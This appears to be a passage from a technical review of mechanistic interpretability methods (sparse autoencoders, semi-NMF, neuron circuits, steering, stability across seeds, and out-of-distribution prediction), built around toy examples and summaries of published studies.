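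Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent, whereas AxBench requires every method to handle each concept on a list. Their results show that some latents steer well once they have the right label, but not that an SAE has a suitable latent for every concept a user might request. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking descriptions than for products.

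### Semi-NMF against sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For steering, they compared 100 semi-NMF parts per layer with three alternatives: 100 random latents from the public Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs, all 100 latents of an SAE trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF, and difference-in-means directions.

They tested detection separately. GPT-4o-mini described each part, then wrote five sentences that express the described concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the part and any token's activation vector. They averaged these values over each group of sentences and calculated

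detection score = log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences).

Averages of 0.30 and 0.20, for example, give a score of log 1.5 = 0.41. More than 75% of the parts had a positive score. A positive score is easy to get, because averages of 0.21 and 0.20 would also produce one, and about half of meaningless parts might have one by chance.

To test steering, they had each model continue the phrase "I think that" while they amplified a direction or its opposite. They used seven strengths and generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 in total. To compare the methods fairly, they matched the strengths by how much each shifted the model's predictions. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for the concept and for fluency.

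Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Its lead over the 100-latent SAE can't be explained by the sentences or the number of units, because both methods used the same ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means suffers because texts about a concept have other things in common, which the average also includes.

Semi-NMF's lead over the public SAEs is harder to interpret. A hundred random latents are a tiny sample of those SAEs, and many may represent something rare or narrow, whereas the semi-NMF parts came from sentences written to express a small set of clear concepts. Training an SAE on the same sentences removes this difference, but an SAE with only 100 latents is far smaller than the ones researchers normally use.

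The scoring also makes success easier for every method. Shafran and colleagues reported each direction's best result over the 14 combinations of strength and sign. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they didn't confirm that choice on separate samples. In later layers, they based the descriptions on the tokens that a direction promotes or suppresses most. The steering test there partly checks whether the direction promotes the words used to describe it, and doesn't show whether the direction's effect matches the inputs that activate it. On 50 rated examples, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with people's scores, which is good enough for comparing methods but not for interpreting small differences.

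Neither steering comparison included single hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues changed a model's answers about state capitals using a few neurons, but they had selected those neurons for that task. None of these studies tested whether neurons can steer open-ended text as well as latents or semi-NMF parts.

### Why successful control can leave the units unknown

With difference-in-means and the other supervised methods, the researcher chooses a concept and then looks for a direction that corresponds to it, whether or not the network uses that concept as a unit.

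The three-feature network shows how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher labels inputs by whether they contain "feature 1 or feature 2". The average activation is (f₁ + f₂)/2 = −f₃/2 on the positive examples and f₃ on the negative ones, so difference-in-means gives

w = −f₃/2 − f₃ = −1.5f₃.

The direction w has a dot product of 0.75 with f₁ and f₂ and −1.5 with f₃, so it perfectly detects "feature 1 or feature 2". It also steers correctly. If the stream holds f₃, adding 4/3 of w turns it into −f₃, and the neurons' output changes from (0, 0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). But no neuron in the network responds to that combined category. It came from the researcher's labels, and grouping features 2 and 3 would have worked just as well.

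Methods trained on the output, such as ReFT-r1 and LoRA, have even more freedom because they can use any change that produces the desired text, including one the model never makes by itself. Prompting gives the best control, and it doesn't identify any internal unit. Barez and colleagues make a related point about the probing studies of the late 2010s, which catalogued much information in networks' activations. They caution that researchers have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

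SAEs and semi-NMF can also produce units that aren't in the network, as the latent for a common pair of features showed. But researchers don't specify which concepts these methods should find, so a successful steering test is stronger evidence about the network. Templeton and colleagues described each latent from the texts that activated it, then steered on prompts where it was inactive. This tested whether the descriptions could predict the effect of steering, and in the reported cases they did.

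Even this evidence is limited, because the interventions were extreme. Fixing the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation made Claude identify itself as the bridge. No ordinary text activates the latent that strongly, so the experiment shows how the direction can affect Claude, but not what the latent contributes to a normal answer. Measuring that contribution requires ablations or swaps at the latent's usual activation strengths.

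## Whether a second analysis finds the same units

If a decomposition reveals a network's own parts, another analysis with a different random seed, dictionary size or method should find them again. Agreement alone doesn't prove the parts are real, because two analyses can be wrong in the same way. For instance, if features 1 and 2 usually occur together in the three-feature network, autoencoders with three latents could all learn −f₁, −f₂ and −f₃, and so agree across seeds while being wrong.

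### What the network fixes and what it leaves open

A second analysis always finds the same hidden neurons, so only their descriptions can vary. SVD also returns the same vectors every time, apart from their signs, unless some singular values are equal or nearly equal. The evidence so far on VPD is that it learns about the same number of weight components in each run, which doesn't show that they are the same components.

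NMF with three parts recovers the small network's hidden neurons exactly, but two parts can't reproduce the data exactly. NMF can keep neurons 1 and 2 and lose feature 3, which leaves a total squared error of 1 over the three inputs. It can also keep neuron 1 and merge the other two into (0, 1, 1). Features 2 and 3 are then both rebuilt as (0, 1/2, 1/2), with a squared error of 1/2 each, so the total is again 1. No two parts do better, so the random start determines whether the second part represents "feature 2" or "feature 2 or 3". Choosing the right number of parts removes this ambiguity only if the data also contain nearly pure examples of each part.

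The weights and biases determine the polytopes, but not how to group them into features. For example, a researcher could sort the small network's six sectors into three pairs of neighbours in two ways. One grouping pairs 100 with 110, 010 with 011, and 001 with 101. The other pairs 110 with 010, 011 with 001, and 101 with 100. The codes in every pair differ by one digit, so Hamming distance gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Real activations may fill the sectors unevenly and so favour one grouping, but the choice then depends on the dataset and the clustering algorithm's settings.

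### Different seeds, different latents

Sparse autoencoders have been tested most thoroughly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on an MLP in Pythia 160M. Both had about 32,000 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Directions that similar lie within about 45 degrees of each other, which is much closer than chance, since two random directions in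 a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04.

By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve they fitted levelled off above zero, so training a few more would probably still have left some latents without a counterpart.

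Many of these unmatched latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. Its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A readable latent can therefore be missing from another run on the same data.

Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with that penalty had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding latents reduced it.

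*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early on. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The reference is a single run, so these figures don't show how well two full runs would have matched. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes the dictionaries converge if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data doesn't determine which one training finds.

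### The same space with different axes

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-workers found that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and another has latents along

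(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

These three directions are also perpendicular and span the same subspace, so a researcher who compared subspaces would find perfect agreement. But the highest similarity between any latent in one dictionary and any in the other is 2/3, so the overlap is zero at a threshold of 0.7.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* treats the recurring subspaces as a sign that the stable unit may be larger than a single latent. This would explain the seed results and still allow for stable units. It fits less well with latents like the one for court citations, whose clear description suggests that its direction matters and not only the subspace that contains it.

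### Larger dictionaries

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on eight GPT-2 small autoencoders ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

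To test completeness, the researchers added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent's direction had a similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, which suggests the smaller dictionary was missing information. They call such latents novel. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually increased the error because the dictionary then represented the same information twice, so they had to replace the smaller dictionary's similar latents with it. When the dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents, or 43%, were novel. One of these responded to "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

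"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for rugby into sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and others. Given the descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

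This shows that many latents have readable components, but not that the network builds them from those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could contain whatever is specific to rugby. Related features may also point in similar directions even if neither is part of the other. The evidence against completeness is stronger, because the novel latents improved the reconstruction of real activations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

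### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the instability is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of K features and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that any other dictionary that meets the same cancellation condition and fits the activations exactly is less efficient. It can't have fewer than K active directions. If it has exactly K, it must contain more than M directions in total, and if it contains fewer than M, it needs at least 2K active on some input.

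The three-feature network satisfies these conditions as long as features occur alone, because K is then 1 and no two of the directions cancel. The opposite dictionary also fits, but it needs two directions per input. If two features can occur together, K is 2 and the condition covers all three directions at once. It fails because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so the proof no longer applies. The misleading latent for a common pair of features appeared in this situation.

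A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every true feature. Such a dictionary should contain the most common features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones, provided that the sparsity is right and any two features sometimes occur apart. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while the overlap between PCA directions was usually zero and never above 15%. In some hierarchies, such as geographical ones, a broad feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew but reappeared in even larger dictionaries.

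These results are good evidence for a stable core of latents, but the core may be small, since 70% of 4,000 latents is about 2% of the largest dictionary. This fits the seed experiments, in which the most frequently active latents tended to recur in every run and the rarest tended not to, with many exceptions. The 70% figure also may not hold for the middle of a language model, which may be less well organised than an embedding model's final vector.

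### Readable latents in random networks

Repeatable and readable latents may reflect the input text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

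In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, training made a clearer difference.

A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves structure in its input. If an input is a sparse sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives x₁(Wf₁) + x₂(Wf₂) + …, with the same strengths along new directions. The network's activations therefore still contain a recognisable pattern for a word like "river", which a latent can detect.

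Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Latents from trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average description score is weak evidence of learned features unless the researcher also reports the score for a random network.

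### Training for agreement and testing for chance

One proposed repair is to train several autoencoders together and reward them for agreeing. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether agreement is a sign of truth, using synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a latent matched one in a second autoencoder, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. They then added a penalty,

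α × (1 − average similarity of each latent to its closest match in the other autoencoder),

averaged over all pairs of autoencoders. They also restarted any autoencoder in which too many latents stayed inactive. On the synthetic data, this recovered more of the true features, and in GPT-2 small it reduced reconstruction error by up to 21%.

In the synthetic data, without the repair, each autoencoder also learned about 5 to 15 latents that closely matched the other autoencoder's latents but no true feature. The repair removed these latents, but nobody could check whether it does so on a real model, where the true features are unknown. Once training rewards autoencoders for agreeing, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. A better test would be to train two groups of autoencoders separately, rewarding agreement only within each group, and then compare the groups.

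Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical test instead. Among thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. For each latent, the method therefore generates a knockoff, a fake variable with the same pattern of correlations as the real one but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then uses all the latents and knockoffs to predict the label, and each latent gets the score

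Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

Useless latents should beat their knockoffs about as often as they lose to them, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method sets the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of these latents, 129 (25%) passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but a real latent for French place names should also fail a test of sentiment. The test also models the latents' activations with a bell curve, although sparse activations are mostly zero, and it covered one autoencoder with one seed. It can help a researcher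 avoid false claims about sentiment, but it doesn't show which latents a second autoencoder would find.

### Many circuits for one small network

When a second analysis finds different units, the circuits built from them change too, and the choice of attribution method can change a circuit even when the units stay the same. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using neurons as units and checking every circuit in a small network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

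They first ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for their steps in the network. Both passed every swap, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. Algorithms for XOR can involve quite different steps. For example, computing "A or B, but not both" requires detecting when both inputs are true, which "A without B, or B without A" doesn't.

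The count of circuits somewhat exaggerates the problem, because adding an irrelevant neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Requiring circuits to be minimal would exclude many of these. The interchange result is harder to dismiss, because it is based on one of the strictest tests in use. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

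Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Language models perform many different tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than a network that computes only XOR. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

### Does the evidence determine the units?

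*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes that SAE features are underdetermined as mechanisms. It argues that researchers accept units because they fit the activations, have good descriptions or respond to interventions as expected. If incompatible sets of units pass these tests equally well, the tests can't show which set the network uses. Joshi and colleagues describe this with equivalence classes, which are groups of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, only an experiment that changes one without the other can separate them.

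Disagreement between analyses is less serious when a better experiment can settle it. In the small network, reconstruction didn't determine which units were right, but an interchange intervention then ruled out the stream coordinates. The disagreement in the XOR network is more worrying because both algorithms passed the interventions too.

Two analyses that find different units can both be right if they describe the network at different levels of detail. For example, "punctuation" and "comma" can both be accurate, and neither has to be the network's only unit. The stitching experiments partly support this, since researchers could swap groups of latents in a small dictionary for more specific ones from a larger dictionary, and reconstruction improved on average. Level of detail explains the seed experiments less well, because both dictionaries had the same size and data. It doesn't explain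 the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the level of detail fixed. They still found conflicting explanations of the same neurons, where one includes a step that detects "both inputs are true" and another has no such step.

Another reply is that stable predictions matter more than stable parts. Méloux and colleagues compare this position to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions from different basic quantities. The data experiments partly support the position. Reconstruction and the detection of concepts from a single latent had nearly reached the reference level when most latents still differed from the reference. But results for removing knowledge from the model varied widely with the amount of data, so the predictions aren't equally stable for every use.

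Predictions can also help to choose between parts. In the small network, a person might describe the latent −f₁ as "feature 2 or feature 3". When feature 2 is present, the opposite dictionary rebuilds it as −f₁ − f₃. Removing −f₁ leaves −f₃ and changes the neurons' output from (0, 1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The description predicts the drop in neuron 2 but not the rise in neuron 1. With the true directions, removing the latent for feature 2 only turns neuron 2 off, as its description predicts.

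Some purposes, however, require different runs to find the same features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to verify properties such as "a model will never lie". A latent that predicts lying can be useful even if another run would divide the concept differently. But failing to find such a latent is weak evidence that the model never lies when a second seed regularly produces readable latents that the first one missed.

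## Whether the units predict behaviour on new inputs and tasks

A circuit found on one set of prompts is more useful if the same units do the same job on other prompts. It should also include units specific to that job, not only units the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani measured both properties on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, naming the recipient in a sentence, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

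### Reuse and specificity

For each of 1,000 training examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's common circuit. They then calculated

reuse = nodes in both the example's circuit and the common circuit / nodes in the example's circuit,

averaged over the examples, and

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own common circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

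Both losses are measured on the same task, with 200 examples not used to find the circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 25 on average, the gap is 35 points.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
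| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Hidden neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Hidden neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next but barely distinguish one task from another. Neurons distinguish tasks but rarely recur.

The gap for heads and blocks is small partly because there are few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so each example's circuit contains 24 of these components. Integrated gradients selected an average of 20 to 24 MLP blocks per circuit, depending on the task. Ablating such a circuit removes most of the model's MLPs, which would damage almost any task. RelP selected more heads, but its gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

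For most tasks, ablating the components that belonged to that task's circuit but not to another's hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning of the text, whatever the task.

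High reuse also doesn't show that a task depends on the circuit. Li and Subramani compared each ablation with removing the same number of random nodes of the same kinds. Ablating the component circuits from RelP removed only 11% more of the original accuracy than ablating random nodes, while ablating the neuron circuits removed about 50% more, despite their low reuse. However, ablating the common neurons for the recipient task didn't change accuracy on that task.

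The two attribution methods often gave different nodes, and their scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. But the contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for which nodes belong to any one circuit.

All the tasks have short answers and involve no multi-step generation, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. The test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so low reuse is a problem even on familiar kinds of input.

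### Learned features and groups of neurons

A single latent can collect a pattern spread over many neurons, so sparse features might combine the advantages of both kinds of unit. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream after each layer. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. Most of the difference between latents and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Latents were about as specific as neurons, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy, respectively. Dictionaries four times as large did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

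The common circuits averaged 226 latents or 2,242 neurons, and ablating either kind did similar damage. But the latent circuits were smaller from the start, because Li and Subramani took 10% of all neurons but only 10% of the latents whose activations differed between the two inputs in a pair. An example's circuit therefore had about 24,000 neurons or between 1,000 and 3,100 latents. The study also covered only one model and did not test transcoders.

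The recipient task shows why reuse can be low even when a model follows the same rule. Ablating the 256 latents shared across the task's examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of latents for each example cut the correct name's probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between examples.

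The three-feature network can show the same effect. Suppose it has to report whether any feature is present, and does so by adding the outputs of its three neurons. Each input activates a different neuron, so each example's circuit is just that neuron. No neuron appears in half the circuits, so reuse is zero even though the rule never changes. Treating the whole layer as one unit raises reuse to 100%, but every other task the network performs also uses that unit.

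Grouping neurons could help, but it makes high reuse easy to achieve. If an example's circuit contained a random 10% of neurons, a group of seven would have a chance of

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

of containing at least one of them. Most random groups of seven would therefore appear in over half the examples and count as part of the common circuit. A fair test would form the groups on one set of examples, measure reuse and specificity on another, and compare them with random groups of the same size. The neuron groups for days of the week suggest that meaningful groups exist, but Shafran and colleagues did not run this test on them. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "soft" subgraph whose members vary with the input.

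### Units that combine a role and a filler

In the recipient task, the role stays the same while the name that fills it changes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes units that distinguish a role from the item that fills it, called the filler. Each filler has a vector f, and each position has a role vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r.

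Take the invented vectors cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb. For "cats chase dogs", cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). For "dogs chase cats", the rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Simply adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the difference in meaning. The proposed formula for an activation vector is

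W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W and b translate the table into the model's own coordinates.

The researchers tested the formula on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They fitted the formula separately at each layer, replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with the formula's values, and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. With the best set of roles, accuracy was within 2.36% of the original on every task.

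The researchers also edited the vectors. To move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, for example, they subtracted the product of the word and its old role, then added the product of the word and its new role. GPT-OSS then responded as if the word had been in the new place. These edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% for prepositional phrases, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors, because later tokens also carry information about the sentence's structure.

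None of the five kinds of unit captures this arrangement directly. An autoencoder could learn a separate latent for every pair of noun and role, such as "cats as subject", and add them up. With 1,000 nouns and 20 roles, it would need 20,000 latents, while the formula needs 1,020 vectors. Both could reproduce the same familiar activations, so the paper compares them on new pairs. The researchers fitted the formula to small networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters, leaving out certain pairs, such as C in third place. If the network represented each pair separately, the formula could match n leftover letters to n empty places only by chance, and would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six when n is 3. When several pairs were new, the formula's accuracy was well above this level in all but one combination of network and task.

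This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good fit to familiar inputs. However, the researchers chose the possible roles themselves, using short inputs with known structures. The best set of roles for GPT-OSS was also the largest in five of the six tasks, but larger sets don't always do better. In the letter networks, a set of 729 roles did worse than one of 21. The method still has to find suitable roles in ordinary text, where nobody can list them beforehand.

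### What evidence a claim needs in order to carry over

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about units using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Observing that a latent is active when a model refuses a request is evidence of association. Changing the latent and measuring the average change in refusals is evidence from intervention. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request if the latent had been active. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

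In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They ranked claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

An intervention can also give the right result on one set of inputs and mislead on another. In the three-feature network, removing feature 2 from the stream has no effect on neuron 1 as long as features occur alone. If features 1 and 2 occur together, removing feature 2 raises neuron 1's output from 1/2 to 1. If the pair makes up a share p of new inputs, and the rest contain single features, the average effect is

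p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2.

A researcher who has measured the effect on each kind of input can predict the new average by changing only p. This requires having tested inputs that contain both features, however many single-feature inputs the original experiment included. Causal transportability is the study of when such predictions are possible, and Joshi and colleagues want researchers to use it to predict where an edit to a model will work.

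They also argue that how certain we must be about the units depends on the use. Separating two classes with a linear classifier doesn't require the right axes. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual units. A subspace that recurs across autoencoders could therefore support steering on new inputs even if the individual latents in it don't recur.

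In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that a rule that depends on few features should continue to work on new data if the old and new data overlap enough on those features and on the ones that determine the answer, even if the data differ in every other way. The theorem isn't about autoencoders, but it explains why a rule that depends on a single latent can still fail on new data. For instance, English examples could not reveal that the living-room latent described earlier would fail on French text.

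### Latents on unfamiliar data

Autoencoders learn to reconstruct their training activations, and this objective doesn't require a latent to keep its meaning on other data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a latent can look reliable on new data because it stays off for unfamiliar inputs. It avoids false positives this way but may miss many real examples of its concept. A latent may also detect an unseen concept accurately while covering only part of that concept's meaning.

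On images from Imagenette, a small image dataset, the best combinations of latents reached F1 scores of 0.897 for TopK autoencoders and 0.752 for ReLU autoencoders. A linear classifier on the original activations reached 0.998. The gap suggests that the latents did not capture information that was easy to read from the activations. It doesn't measure how well either method generalises, because the classifier relied more on labels and was scored on its training data.

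*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that latents gave better accuracy on unfamiliar data than the original embeddings. In the vision model DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents scored above 0.99 on a measure of how well a unit covers a broad category, compared with six random directions and none of the model's own 61,440 units. A latent for a broad category may carry over better to new examples than one for a specific object. But a classifier can draw on many latents, so higher accuracy doesn't show that any one of them keeps its meaning.

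### Predictions made in advance

The most useful explanation would predict a failure before anyone saw it. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. There is better evidence that explanations can predict the effects of interventions, such as replacing Texas with California in the Dallas example, but that example involved only one prompt.

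*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses latents to predict how training a model further in one domain will affect its performance in others. It makes this prediction before the training, based on the latents that shift most. To support using latents, the paper reports, among other evidence, that the 1% of latents that shift most account for more of the total change than the top 1% of the model's own coordinates. Some of this concentration is expected because few latents are active at a time. The method also assumes that latents are monosemantic, which is a risky assumption given absorption and splitting.

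In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make the clearest predictions of failure. In one of their five tasks, a language model must judge whether an item's price lies between two amounts. They start with a causal model of how the language model solves the task in dollars, then use interchange interventions to find the subspace that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then change the dollar sign to a lira sign, which makes the language model less accurate, and try to predict which of its answers are wrong.

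For each new prompt, they copy the value in that subspace into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. The prediction is based on

score = average probability, after the copy, of the answer that the model gave to the new prompt.

A high score means the answer follows from the intermediate result and is probably correct, while a low score suggests it depends on something else. The method doesn't require the right answer. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On altered inputs they did significantly better than earlier methods, with the copying method improving average AUC by 13.84%.

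The method needs the model's answer, so it can identify a likely error only after the model responds, though before anyone checks the response. It could also miss some errors. If the model misreads a price in lira, the copied value will carry the mistake into the familiar prompts, where it may produce the same wrong answer and therefore a high score. The researchers also need a causal model of the task before they start, and they had only a partial one for the more open-ended tasks.

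Huang and colleagues used subspaces fitted to variables that researchers had already proposed, so their results don't show whether neurons or sparse latents would predict errors as well as the subspaces did. Researchers could compare all three by repeating the copying test with the intermediate result assigned to each kind of unit in turn.
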